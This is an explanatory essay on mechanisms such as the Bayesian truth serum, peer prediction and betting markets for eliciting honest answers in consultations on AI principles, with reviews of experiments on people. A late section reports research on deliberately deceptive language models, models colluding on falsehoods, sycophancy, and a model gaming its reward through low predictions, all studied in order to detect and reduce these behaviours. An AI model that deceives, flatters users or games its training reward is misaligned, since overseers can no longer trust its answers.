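If the principle is contested, adding "disapprove" to an approver's answer raises the probability of "contested" from 0.4 to 0.727, and adding it to a disapprover's answer raises it from 0.8 to 0.941. Since 60 per cent of peers approve, the average increase in log probability is 0.6 × ln(0.727/0.4) + 0.4 × ln(0.941/0.8) ≈ 0.42, as in the table. The logarithmic rule therefore scores the respondent's answer as a contribution to a forecast. Because that rule is proper, respondents do best with the answer that leads to the forecast they would make themselves, which is their sincere answer.

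### What the theorem assumes

Prelec proved that sincere answers and predictions form a strict equilibrium, meaning that if everyone else is honest, anyone who gives a false answer or prediction expects to earn less. The result covers questions with any number of answers, so an organiser could treat each consistent judgment set as one answer. In the climbing example, respondents would pick one of four sets and predict how many people would pick each.

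The theorem requires a large population and a common prior, but the organisers don't have to know the prior. When people believed that support was either 95 or 75 per cent, Miller and colleagues' payments rewarded disapprovers for lying. Under the truth serum, respondents' predictions shift with their beliefs, and a disapprover expects a score of +0.23 for telling the truth and −0.08 for lying.

The theorem also requires people who give the same answer to have the same expectations about everyone else, and people who give different answers to have different ones. This condition is strong, and the members of the small religious community do not meet it because they regard their own disapproval as no evidence about anyone else. If everyone else meets it, these members expect to score −0.20 for telling the truth and −0.02 for lying, so asking for predictions does not remove their incentive to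 lie.

Finally, respondents must have no interest in the result beyond the payment. Lehmann (2025) makes the same assumption in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, which reviews more than 25 mechanisms of this general kind. Lehmann notes that an adviser who also cares about the decision calls for different mechanisms.

How much this matters depends on how likely one answer is to change the result. At $10 a point, a lie costs a disapprover about $3. If their answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding a vote, lying is worthwhile only if they value the result at more than about $30,000. On the small panel described earlier, a false answer changed the verdict with probability 2/9, so the same penalty would deter only people who valued the result at less than $13.50.

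### Other equilibria, and scores below zero

For finite groups, the formula adds one imaginary approval and one imaginary disapproval to the count to avoid shares of zero. Honesty is not the only equilibrium. If everybody approves regardless of what they think, and predicts accordingly, everyone scores zero. A lone dissenter would also score zero, so nobody gains by deviating. If everybody instead swaps the meanings of "approve" and "disapprove", the scores are the same as under honesty.

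Honest respondents also average zero when information and prediction scores count equally, because the scores cancel out across the group. In the example, approvers expect a total of about −0.05 and disapprovers +0.14. Organisers would have to add a fixed payment to persuade approvers to take part, and they could not use payments to steer the group away from unanimous approval.

Giving the predictions less weight helps, and any positive weight still rewards an accurate prediction. At half weight, honest respondents average about +0.03, while respondents who all answer "approve" still get zero. But those who actually approve would expect slightly less than zero from honesty, so they would prefer the unanimous equilibrium once they knew their own view.

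Witkowski and Parkes point out that extreme predictions can produce infinitely negative scores. For example, someone who predicts that nobody will disapprove receives such a score if anyone does.

### Versions for small groups

Witkowski and Parkes show that the original method can reward lying in a group of three. This also happens in the 90/60 example. With three people, each information score depends on one other person's answer plus the two imaginary ones, which make rare answers look common. An approver then expects to score −0.27 per comparison for telling the truth and +0.47 for lying. The group size needed to prevent this depends on the prior, which the organisers don't know.

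Their robust version works for yes-or-no questions with any group of three or more. To score person 1's answer, the organisers use person 2's prediction and person 3's answer:

1. Take person 2's prediction, y, of the share who will approve.
2. Let δ be the smaller of y and 1 − y. If person 1 approves, raise the prediction to y + δ. If person 1 disapproves, lower it to y − δ.
3. Score the adjusted prediction against person 3's actual answer, using the quadratic scoring rule. A prediction q earns 2q − q² if person 3 approves and 1 − q² if not.

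Person 1 also earns a quadratic score for their own prediction.

Suppose person 2 approves and so predicts 0.78. Then δ is 0.22, and person 1's answer moves the prediction to 1 if they say they approve, or to 0.56 if they say they disapprove. A disapprover who knew that person 2 approved would expect person 3 to approve with probability 0.68, which is closer to 0.56. An approver would put the probability at 0.81, which is closer to 1. Under the quadratic rule, the expected loss is the square of the distance between the prediction and what the person believes, so both do better by telling the truth. The logarithmic rule lacks this property. The same argument works if person 2 disapproves, so person 1 does better by being honest and doesn't need to know whether person 2 approves.

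All scores lie between 0 and 2, so nobody ever owes money. The method still requires a common prior.

Extending this to more than two possible answers requires a further assumption. In *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals*, Radanovic and Faltings (2013) first prove that payments based only on people's answers cannot ensure honesty for every set of beliefs they might hold. The organisers therefore need predictions or some knowledge of those beliefs. Paying for agreement would be enough if everyone thought their own answer was the most common, but the disapprovers in the example do not think theirs is.

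Their mechanism for questions with several possible answers uses a weaker condition, which they call self-predicting. People who hold an answer must expect it to be more common than people who hold any other answer expect it to be. Disapprovers meet this condition because they expect 34 per cent disapproval, while approvers expect 22 per cent. The condition could fail on a rating scale. People who "strongly agree" may see themselves as extreme and expect nearly everyone else to choose "agree", so they might predict a larger share for "agree" than the people who chose it do.

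In a later paper, *Incentives for Truthful Information Elicitation of Continuous Signals*, Radanovic and Faltings (2014) drop that condition while still allowing small groups and multiple answers. Their mechanism penalises people who give the same answer but make different predictions. The drawback is that some dishonest equilibria have higher payoffs than honesty.

### Betting instead of predicting

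Many people find it hard to state percentages. Baillon (2017), in *Bayesian markets to elicit private information*, replaces the prediction with a decision to trade or not:

1. Each person answers yes or no.
2. The organisers draw a price at random between $0 and $1 for an asset that will pay, in dollars, the share of people who answered yes.
3. People who answered yes may buy the asset at this price, and people who answered no may sell it. They trade with the organisers, not with one another.
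4. The organisers sell to the yes side only if a majority of the no side wants to sell, and buy from the no side only if a majority of the yes side wants to buy.

In the example, approvers expect the asset to pay 78 cents and disapprovers 66 cents. Trade takes place only at prices between the two. Disapprovers who claim to approve may only buy, and would want to do so only below 66 cents. Honest disapprovers won't sell at those prices, so no trade happens and the lie earns nothing. With honest answers, each person expects a profit of (0.78 − 0.66)²/2 = $0.0072, because trade happens only 12 per cent of the time and then earns 6 cents on average. Organisers would need to raise the stakes a good deal. People can also lose money, for example by paying 72 cents for an asset that turns out to be worth 60.

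If everyone gives the same answer, nobody trades or earns anything, so unanimous approval is no longer attractive. Baillon also shows that small departures from a common prior do no harm, as long as people's own answers still shift their expectations in the right direction. With few participants, the organisers can base the value of each person's asset on the answers of three others, which works for groups of four or more.

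The markets handle only yes-or-no questions. Baillon also warns against using them where people see themselves as fundamentally different from others, perhaps because of their political views, or where they have other reasons to lie. In the latter case the payments still push towards honesty, but the outcome is uncertain.

Later designs also use bets. In *Simple bets to elicit private signals*, by Baillon and Xu (2021), people bet on how the rating of an item they have judged will compare with that of a random item. *Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information*, by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2024), describes a market in which forming an opinion takes effort that people can choose not to make. In equilibrium, they make the effort and trade according to what they have learned. This matters for public consultations because many participants will not have thought about a principle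 before.

### Matching people by their answers

Choice matching keeps the predictions but uses a simpler payment. Under the rule proposed by Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019), in *Honesty via Choice-Matching*, each person receives

λ × (their own prediction score) + (1 − λ) × (the average prediction score of the others who gave the same answer)

Here λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the organisers choose. If nobody else chose one of the available answers, the person gets zero.

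A person's answer determines which group's predictions count toward their score. Disapprovers expect other disapprovers to make predictions similar to their own, which they consider the best available. With the logarithmic rule, the group's average score gives disapprovers the same incentive as Miller and colleagues' payment, but the participants supply the two forecasts themselves.

In an honest equilibrium, it is enough for people with the same view to make predictions that are closer to one another's than to those of people with different views, even if they aren't identical. Not everyone has to make a prediction. In principle, four people's predictions are enough for a yes-or-no question, and everyone else can just answer the question and receive their group's average.

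Cvitanić and colleagues prove that if people with the same view behave alike, the only strict equilibria are honesty and its relabelled versions. If everyone approves, still nobody gains by deviating, but everyone gets zero. Logarithmic scores are negative, so organisers who use them should add a constant to give honest people more than zero.

People may answer falsely under this rule if they think that another group predicts better. Cvitanić and colleagues give the example of a survey about occupations, in which a respondent might claim to be a labour economist to share the economists' scores. In a consultation on AI, participants might suspect that people who support a detailed technical principle know more about public opinion, and so claim to support it too. The organisers can then replace the prediction with another task that people with different answers would do differently. For example,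 a company testing a new product could let people choose an existing product as a prize, but sometimes give them the prize chosen by someone who gave the new product the same rating.

### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

All these methods pay people for their reports and leave the collective decision to some other rule. For example, organisers could use the truth serum and then adopt whatever the majority approves, even if those who disapprove receive a bonus.

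But the same data can also determine the result. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose selecting the answer that is more popular than people predict. When they asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who said no, presumably because they knew the capital is Harrisburg, expected to be in the minority. So "yes" was less popular than predicted, and the rule correctly picked "no".

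Giving more weight to confident voters would not have fixed this. Prelec and colleagues show why with a model of two questions, the second being whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
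| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The votes and the confidence levels are identical, so no rule based on them alone can get both questions right. Only the predictions differ.

The general argument compares the actual world with one in which the other answer is correct. Evidence for an answer is more common where that answer is true, so the correct answer gets a larger share of the vote in the actual world than in the other. Respondents don't know which world they are in, so each predicts a weighted average of the two vote shares. On average, they therefore underestimate the vote for the correct answer, unless everybody votes for it. The proof assumes ideal respondents and two possible answers. With more answers, people may underestimate several of them, and the rule requires a more elaborate formula.

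This rule may suit factual questions, such as whether information about climbing without a rope is safe to give to anyone. A minority might have seen accident figures and know that most people have not. The rule would let that minority's answer win even though it would lose a majority vote. It cannot help if the evidence is misleading.

Deciding the result this way gives people a new reason to lie, because they can help an answer win by predicting little support for it. If 60 per cent approve in the 90/60 example, the average prediction of approval is 73 per cent, and "disapprove" wins. If 17 per cent of participants, all of them approvers, falsely predicted that nobody would approve, the average would fall below 60 per cent and "approve" would win. Prelec and colleagues suggest using the truth serum's payments to discourage this, but those payments work only on people who care more about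 the money than the result.

### Why the argument does not carry over to values

In that example, the rule selects the view held by 40 per cent of the population because more people disapprove than anyone expected. On a question of fact, such as which city is the capital, a surprisingly common answer is evidence about the fact itself. When people say whether they approve of a principle, the two possible worlds differ only in how many people approve. The surprise then shows that the principle is contested, which the organisers can see by counting the answers, but not that the 60 per cent are mistaken.

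If the truth serum's two scores count equally and the principle is contested, a disapprover's total exceeds an approver's by ln(0.8/0.4), or about 0.69, because the disapprover gave a probability of 0.8 to the principle being contested and the approver gave 0.4. The people with high scores are therefore those who had the better idea of public opinion. They may also know the answer to a factual question, but on a question of value they may know only that many others share their view.

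The result would also depend on how much approval people expect, which has nothing to do with the principle itself. Suppose two towns each approve of the principle by 60 to 40, but people in the first predict 73 per cent approval and those in the second predict 50. The rule would reject the principle in the first town and accept it in the second. If an accurate opinion poll appeared before the vote, everyone would predict 60 per cent, and neither answer would be surprisingly popular.

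If there are moral facts and people's intuitions are evidence about them, as some philosophers think, the argument could in principle apply to values. But disapproval of a moral principle would have to be more common if the principle were wrong than if it were right, and respondents would need a reasonable idea of how common it would be in each case. People can estimate this for answers about state capitals because they know how others learn them or guess wrong. It is hard to see how anyone could estimate what share of the public would approve of a principle if it were morally mistaken.

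## Tests of these payments on people and on language models

The theorems about peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum assume that people want the highest payment and can work out how to get it. Real participants may not understand the payments, may not believe the organisers, or may not care about a few dollars. Experiments can examine these problems, but the payments are designed for questions whose answers nobody can check, so an experimenter can't count the lies. Every study needs some other sign of honesty, and the results depend a good deal on which one the researchers chose.

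### Names that nobody could have recognised

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked people which items on a list they recognised, having invented a third of the items. In the first of their five experiments, 133 people at two universities said whether they recognised each of 72 names and terms, and predicted how many others would claim to. In the truth serum groups, the top-scoring third of participants received $25. In the other groups, a randomly chosen third did. Some participants also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to lie.

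| Share of items people claimed to recognise | Random bonus | Random bonus plus 10 cents an item | Truth serum | Truth serum plus 10 cents an item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented items | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| Real items | 58% | 71% | 57% | 57% |

The truth serum cancelled the whole effect of the 10-cent payments. The experimenters had made the bonus large enough to do this. A participant could have earned about $4 more by claiming to recognise everything, but the bonus, a one-in-three chance of $25, was worth $8.33 on average.

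The scores also favoured honesty, but only among people who were mostly honest. Under the truth serum alone, claiming an invented item scored −0.99 on average and denying it scored +0.34. In the group that earned 10 cents an item without the truth serum, the same formula would have scored a false claim +0.23 and a denial +0.08, because false claims there were more common than people predicted.

People can make false claims by mistake. In the second experiment, with 117 students online, 54 per cent of the people under the truth serum said they recognised the invented term "interjunction", presumably confusing it with "interjection". The list of invented items also included "capacitance", a standard term in electronics. Under the truth serum, claims to recognise it fell by 27 percentage points, and claims to recognise Vicente Fox, a real former president of Mexico, fell by 19. The truth serum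 may therefore have reduced false claims partly by making people more cautious about saying yes.

The fifth experiment was closer to a public consultation and used a different standard of honesty, a binding vote. Participants voted on whether everyone in the study should donate $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US agency that funds arts projects. In the binding vote, 44 per cent were in favour, compared with 76 per cent in a hypothetical vote. When the hypothetical vote came with truth serum payments, 47 per cent were in favour, or 50 per cent among people who had practised with the payments first. The binding vote is a reasonable standard because nobody can gain by misreporting in a majority vote on a single yes-or-no question.

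But the four groups averaged fewer than 30 people. Lehmann describes a similar experiment by Barrage and Lee in which the truth serum closed less of the gap. There, 40 per cent voted to donate when the vote was binding, 81 per cent when it was hypothetical, and 66 per cent when it was hypothetical with the truth serum. The effect appeared only among women and inexperienced respondents.

### Coin flips and dice

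In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017), Frank, Cebrian and colleagues asked 3,854 people online to flip a coin five times and report the results, and paid them one cent for each reported head. The researchers could not tell whether any one person lied, but they knew what honest answers would look like on average. They told participants in the truth serum group that an algorithm would assess how truthful they were and that the top third would receive 50 cents.

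Honest reports would have been about 50 per cent tails. The control group reported 43 per cent and the truth serum group 47 per cent. If nobody reported a head as a tail, the control group reported about 14 per cent of their tails as heads, and the truth serum group about 6 per cent. The groups were large enough that these results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

Yet the truth serum gives people no reason to report a coin flip honestly. Its theorem applies only when people can learn something about others' answers from their own. A person's own flip doesn't help them predict other people's, because everyone already knows how often a fair coin lands tails. If everyone reports honestly and predicts 50 per cent, both answers get an information score of zero, and the extra cent for reporting heads makes it pay more. Participants also never saw their scores while reporting, so the improvement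 must have come from what the researchers told them.

In a second experiment, about 3,000 people reported dice rolls. One group only read about the algorithm, another also saw the current score next to each possible answer, and a control group did neither. The first two groups reported more honestly than the control group, but seeing the scores brought no significant further improvement. All three groups still reported higher totals than honest reporting would produce.

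In a third experiment, participants chose their own pay, between 10 cents and $1, for a quiz on US state capitals. The visible scores did change their choices, but no one knows what an honest amount would have been, so this shows only that people noticed the scores.

### The score and the announcement

Lehmann calls it the "intimidation method" when researchers tell people that honesty pays and keep the formula to themselves. Most studies of the truth serum use it, so they mainly test whether people believe the claim. The claim is also not strictly true, because honesty maximises the expected score only if others are honest and the theorem's other assumptions hold. (Whether organisers may make such a claim is partly a question of legitimacy.)

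In their third experiment, Weaver and Prelec gave 27 people the list of real and invented items but did not explain the payments, ask for honesty or ask for predictions. After each answer, participants saw what they had earned, based on scores from the second experiment. Overall, they claimed to recognise 19 per cent of the invented items, compared with 24 per cent in the earlier control group and 13 per cent in the truth serum group. This share fell as they went along, and by the last quarter of the list they were claiming fewer invented items than either group, although only the difference from the control group was statistically significant.

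The best evidence that the score itself can make people more honest comes from 27 people who received feedback 60 times. The result depended on a population that had already answered fairly honestly, since that population supplied the scores.

The fourth experiment compared the truth serum with a signed oath to tell the truth. Both groups earned 15 cents for each item they claimed to recognise. People who signed the oath claimed to recognise 52 per cent of the invented items, compared with 21 per cent for people under the truth serum. A promise evidently does little to stop people from lying, even for small payments. The experiment doesn't show whether the truth serum did better because of the money or because people thought the researchers could catch them lying.

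Baillon, Peker and van der Zee avoided this problem when they tested a betting market. According to Lehmann, they explained the payments in full and did not hint that honesty was the best strategy. Participants had to work out which of two boxes of marbles was the true one, and could first do an unpaid task to draw a marble from the true box. People who bet on other people's answers did more of these tasks than people on flat pay, but fewer than people who bet on the correct answer. More effort also led to more accurate answers. In a second study, the bets led 10 per cent more people to admit breaking safety guidance on infectious disease, but participants said they understood the survey less well.

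A separate test of Baillon's original Bayesian markets found no effect on people's reports. Choice matching pays people partly for the predictions or choices of others who gave the same answer. In a Warsaw survey, Zawojska and Krawczyk matched people by how much they would pay for solar panels, and paid them according to how much their group gave to reforestation. This design relies on the assumption that people who value one also value the other, but only 54 per cent of respondents believed this, and 25 per cent expected the opposite.

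### A game in which the players learned to stop telling the truth

Explaining the payments is risky because people may find an answer that pays better than honesty. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Trick or Treat* with a game about Halloween. A group of children visits one of two houses, each equally likely. One house hands out M&M's 20 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent, and both hand out gummy bears otherwise. Each player privately receives one sweet and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown pays each player according to how their claim compares with the others'. The researchers knew which sweet each player had, so they could see every lie.

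In the first version, three players played 20 rounds together. After each round they saw what the others had claimed. The clown compared each claim with that of one randomly chosen player:

| | Other player claims M&M's | Other player claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| Player claims M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Player claims gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

A player who has gummy bears and expects the other two to be honest does better by telling the truth, which pays 90 cents on average, than by lying, which pays 57 cents. But if just one of the others always claims M&M's, lying pays $1.04 and the truth about 60 cents.

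The share of games in which all the players claimed M&M's regardless of what they had received rose from 8 per cent at the start to about 46 per cent by the end. Players settled on honesty in only 5 per cent of the games. The players earned $1.13 per round on average, more than the 91 cents they would have earned if everyone had been honest.

The researchers then changed the payments to make this kind of agreement less attractive:

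| Payment | Games that reached an uninformative equilibrium | Games that reached the truthful equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on M&M's pays most | About 46% (always M&M's) | About 5% |
| Agreeing on either sweet pays the same | 36% (always gummy bears) | Under 4% |
| Four players, agreement by all four is not an equilibrium | 11% (random claims), under 5% (fixed claims) | None |
| Four players, agreement by all four pays less than honesty | Under 2% | None |

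The last two rules stopped most groups from coordinating on a fixed answer, as the theory predicts, but only 20 per cent of players were honest throughout under the third rule and 16 per cent under the fourth. Many players seem to have tried things out at random, perhaps because the payments were hard to follow.

For comparison, 411 people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round, and two-thirds of them told the truth in every round. The payments being tested therefore seem to have made people less honest, though the comparison is not quite fair. People on flat pay could not see anyone else's claims, so they had nobody to imitate. Honesty also took no effort, since they only had to report the sweet on the screen. Lehmann points out that flat pay may do worse when people have to work to form an opinion, as they did with the marbles.

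Gao and colleagues tested a type of payment that includes Miller and colleagues' original method as a special case. They did not test the later designs that combine bonuses and penalties across several questions. Under those designs, always giving the same answer earns nothing, so the first result might have been different.

### Admissions and opinions

Of the experiments above, only the survey about safety guidance asked people to admit anything embarrassing. *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (John, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2012) anonymously surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable practices in their own research. The researchers could not check the answers, so they treated more admissions as a sign of more honesty. The truth serum increased admissions, especially for practices that respondents considered harder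 to defend. This pattern supports the researchers' interpretation, because people have more reason to hide those practices.

Two later studies, both registered reports, were less favourable. In a registered report, reviewers approve the methods before researchers collect data, so researchers can't choose their analysis to suit the results.

Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022), in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, repeated an earlier study by Schoenegger that had found an effect. They asked 706 people in the UK how far they agreed with seven statements on subjects such as torture, modesty and moral responsibility. To find out which part of the truth serum mattered, they used four groups:

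- *Control*: a flat payment of £1.15. These people predicted others' answers only after giving all their own.
- *Extra money*: the same, plus £1 for the third of participants with the highest "quality scores".
- *Prediction*: the flat payment, with a prediction next to each question.
- *Truth serum*: a prediction next to each question, the announcement about an algorithm, and £1 for the top third.

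Nobody knows what these people sincerely think about torture, so the study could only look for changes in their answers. It found no significant difference between the truth serum and control groups on any of the seven statements. The average difference, on a scale from 0 (identical groups) to 1, was 0.087, compared with 0.117 in the earlier study.

*Reassessing the use of the Bayesian Truth Serum as an incentive-compatible design* (Ostojic, 2022) includes an objection from a statistical reviewer, Zoltan Dienes, that the study was too small to detect every effect of interest. He advised the researchers to "reserve judgment", and they did. Dienes is right that the study could have missed small effects, but the measured difference of 0.087 between the groups is not evidence of one. The measure can't be negative, and as the study calculated it, two groups of this size with identical views would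 differ by about 0.1 by chance alone.

The same study is the only one that directly tests whether predicting other people's answers changes one's own. The prediction group answered differently from the control group on one statement, about the nature of truth. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, and none of the differences between groups remained significant under tests that allow for chance variation in both groups. The prediction task can't explain the results for invented names in the first experiment, or for coin flips, because the control groups there made predictions too. It could have contributed to the donation vote result, because only the truth serum groups predicted how others would vote.

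### Fewer undesirable opinions under the truth serum

In *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) asked 877 people from six English-speaking countries to rate their agreement with ten statements from 1 to 5. Examples include "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups" and "Younger people are usually more productive than older people at their jobs." They assumed that people tend to hide such views, so they took more agreement to mean more honesty.

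One group received ordinary pay of £1. The other two groups read the announcement about the algorithm and could earn up to £1 more. One of these received the first half of its bonus midway, as proof that the researchers would pay. Everyone made predictions, so the task differed only in the announcement and the bonus.

Total scores, which could range from 10 to 50, averaged 25.0 under ordinary pay, 23.1 under the truth serum and 22.9 with the early payment. The difference of about two points is 0.36 standard deviations, which is fairly large for a survey experiment, and it goes in the wrong direction. The early payment made no difference, which counts against the common explanation that the truth serum fails when people doubt they will get the money.

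One explanation is that people may feel watched when they read that an algorithm will judge their answers, and so give the answers they think the researchers want. If so, the announcement that reduced lying about coins would increase lying on questions where the honest answer is embarrassing.

But the researchers may also have been wrong about which answers were honest. Neville and Williams suggest that some people unthinkingly agree that the young are more productive, then disagree once they consider the question properly. The groups differed significantly on only four of the ten statements. People under the truth serum gave more acceptable answers on three of these, including the one about productivity, and less acceptable answers on the fourth.

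Carelessness could also produce a gap. Someone who clicks at random scores 30 on average, so if the announcement made people pay more attention, the average would fall without anyone becoming less honest. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the whole gap, however. If careful people average 23, about 29 per cent of the ordinary-pay group and nobody in the other groups would have to have clicked at random. The researchers included no attention checks because they wanted the truth serum to deal with carelessness by itself.

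In several of these experiments, the truth serum made people claim less. They recognised fewer names, reported fewer heads, promised fewer donations and agreed with fewer harsh statements. Researchers interpreted the first three changes as greater honesty and the last as less honesty. A general increase in caution would explain all four, but not the psychologists' admissions. Organisers who ask whether people approve of an AI principle cannot know in advance whether caution would bring the answers closer to what people think.

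In a review published shortly before this last study, Lehmann concluded that telling people honesty pays makes their reports more accurate. That conclusion now looks too broad. Lehmann was more cautious about the payments themselves and advised against using them in policy yet, because the evidence is sparse and weak.

### Scoring language models by what their answers reveal

Researchers have also applied these methods to AI models, where the scores serve as a training signal instead of a payment. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, address the problem of checking models that know more than whoever checks them. Their method works as follows:

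1. Several models answer the same question.
2. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one of these answers is without having seen the others.
3. The expert reads a second model's answer and estimates the probability of the first answer again.
4. The second model earns the increase in the logarithm of that probability.

The procedure repeats this for every pairing of models and every expert. If the second model's answer raises the expert's estimate from 0.2 to 0.5, that model earns ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. If the answer lowers the estimate to 0.1, the model loses about 0.69. The idea is that a model that understands a question can often help predict others' mistakes, but a less informed model can't help predict a better informed one.

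The researchers paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each question, about 120,000 pairs in all, and trained a model to prefer the higher-scoring one. The model had 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count roughly indicates its size), and earlier training had made it deceptive. The new training restored most of the truthfulness the model had lost, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters, about a sixtieth as many. The researchers measured truthfulness as agreement with answers they knew to be correct but did not use in the training.

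The usual alternative is to have another model judge each answer directly. In the training experiment, peer prediction with the tiny expert did better than both a judge of the same size and one with 7 billion parameters. When the researchers used the scores to tell honest models from deceptive ones, judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked even when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the expert's size, and it became more resistant to deception as the gap widened. A likely reason is that the expert only has to estimate whether one answer makes another more likely, while a judge has to decide whether an answer is right, and a capable model can make a wrong answer convincing.

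Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium when all the models share a prior, and that no other equilibrium has a higher payoff. When priors differ, they prove that honesty is approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts. The number needed depends on how much one answer can reveal about another and how far the priors differ. If the bounds on these two quantities add up to 1, a question with four possible answers needs about 720 participants and 720 experts to limit the gain from lying to 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. The training experiment used four copies of one model as participants.

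The proofs consider models that each decide how to alter their own answer, but do not cover models that collude on a falsehood. If several models give the same false answer and the expert did not expect it, each one makes the others easier to predict and so raises its own score. Copies of the same model might do this without planning to, because they share a mistaken belief.

### The truth serum as a training reward

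In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) use the truth serum to train models against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user appears to believe. They give a model a true-or-false question and the user's opinion, and sample a group of responses. Each response contains an answer and a prediction of how many answers in the group will be "true". The truth serum formula scores the responses against one another, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This doesn't use the correct answer, because the formula only compares the group's answers with its predictions.

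After training, the model changed its answer under pressure from the user 4 per cent of the time, down from 23 per cent, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80 to 93 per cent. The method did better than one of three existing methods that need correct answers for training, and about as well as the other two, but it used considerably more computing power.

The researchers then compared four mechanisms. Two were forms of the robust truth serum that Witkowski and Parkes designed for small groups. Another, the Peer Truth Serum, pays people for matching a peer's answer, and pays more when that answer is rare.

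| Mechanism | Uses predictions | Pays more for rarer answers | Honesty pays at least as well as other equilibria | Reduced sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian truth serum | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robust truth serum | Yes | No | No | No |
| Randomised robust truth serum | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Peer Truth Serum | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the two mechanisms that pay more for rarer answers worked. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture, from four mechanisms and one dataset, that this extra payment reduces sycophancy, not the ranking of the equilibria. The results do show that a mechanism's theoretical guarantees are a poor predictor of how well it trains a model. The original truth serum succeeded without a guarantee for small groups, while the robust versions, which have one, failed.

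When the researchers stopped rewarding accurate predictions but kept the information score, the improvement disappeared, even though the Peer Truth Serum works without predictions. One possible reason is that the model can raise a response's information score by predicting little support for its answer. If nothing penalises bad predictions, training may teach the model to do that instead of answering honestly.

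### Why trained models are a poor guide to paid people

After each group of responses, training directly adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This does not depend on the model understanding the formula, trusting the researchers or wanting money. A survey participant may do none of these things, and then even the best scoring rule has no effect.

The theory's assumptions also fit language models better than people. Mytsyk and colleagues argue that responses sampled from one model automatically share a prior because they come from the same parameters and the same prompt. People bring different experiences to a question. They may also care about the result of a vote, whereas the models' training rewarded only the score.

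These studies are still useful evidence about the scores because they show how answers change under repeated pressure to score higher. In the tests with true-or-false questions, this pressure made the answers more accurate. The nearest human equivalents are experiments in which people saw their earnings after every answer, such as the one with unexplained payments and the Halloween game. The 27 people with the list of names moved towards honesty over 60 answers, while most of the Halloween players moved away from it over at least 20 rounds. In each case they moved towards what paid better. Someone who votes once on a list of AI principles and hears about a bonus weeks later has no chance to learn what pays better.

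## Discussion before the vote

Organisers can also let participants talk before they vote, which requires neither a lottery nor payments. Discussion could reduce misreporting by giving everyone the same information, since people who turn out to agree have no reason to lie. It could also shift their preferences into a pattern in which honest voting is safe, or make lies harder to maintain because people have to defend their answers publicly. But someone who gains nothing by misreporting their vote may still gain by misreporting evidence during the discussion that others will use to decide theirs.

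### A jury that shares its evidence

Most of the theory concerns juries. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, describe three jurors and a defendant who is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Each juror privately sees one piece of evidence, which points the right way with probability p. All three want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but they need different amounts of evidence:

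- A cautious juror wants to convict only if all three pieces point to guilt.
- A tough juror wants to convict if at least one piece does.

If p is 0.8, the defendant is 98 per cent likely to be guilty when all three pieces point to guilt, 80 per cent likely when two do and 20 per cent likely when one does. A panel could face the same problem with proposition (b), that information about climbing without a rope is safe to give to anyone. Its members may have read different studies, and some will want stronger evidence than others before accepting the claim.

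Before voting, the jurors hold a straw poll in which each says which verdict their evidence supports. Nobody can check these reports, and jurors face no penalty for lying.

If all three jurors have the same standard, none of them gains by lying. When they report honestly, everyone learns how many pieces of evidence point to guilt, and all three want the same verdict. A lie could only lead the others to a verdict that the liar likes less. Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, used this kind of straw poll to defend unanimous verdicts against the charge that they lead jurors to vote strategically. Austen-Smith and Feddersen explain that the result holds under every voting rule if the jurors would always agree once they had seen all the evidence.

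Suppose everybody knows that two jurors are cautious and one is tough, and that the tough juror's evidence points to innocence. The tough juror's report can change the verdict only if both colleagues have evidence of guilt, because otherwise the cautious jurors will acquit anyway. In that case, two of the three pieces of evidence point to guilt, so the tough juror wants a conviction. Telling the truth would lead to an acquittal, so the tough juror lies. The cautious jurors can work this out, so they can't rely on the report.

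The theorems about strategyproof voting don't cover this lie, because they take each person's sincere judgment as given. The tough juror votes sincerely, and the lie works by changing the others' sincere judgments before they vote.

### When jurors don't know each other's standards

Honesty can return if the jurors are unsure who is cautious and who is tough. Suppose each juror is cautious with probability q and knows only their own type. Under majority voting, a tough juror with evidence of innocence can change the verdict by lying in two situations:

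- Both colleagues are cautious and have evidence of guilt. The lie produces a conviction that the juror wants. This happens with probability q² × p(1 − p).
- Both colleagues are tough and have evidence of innocence. The lie produces a conviction that the juror doesn't want. This happens with probability (1 − q)² × (p³ + (1 − p)³).

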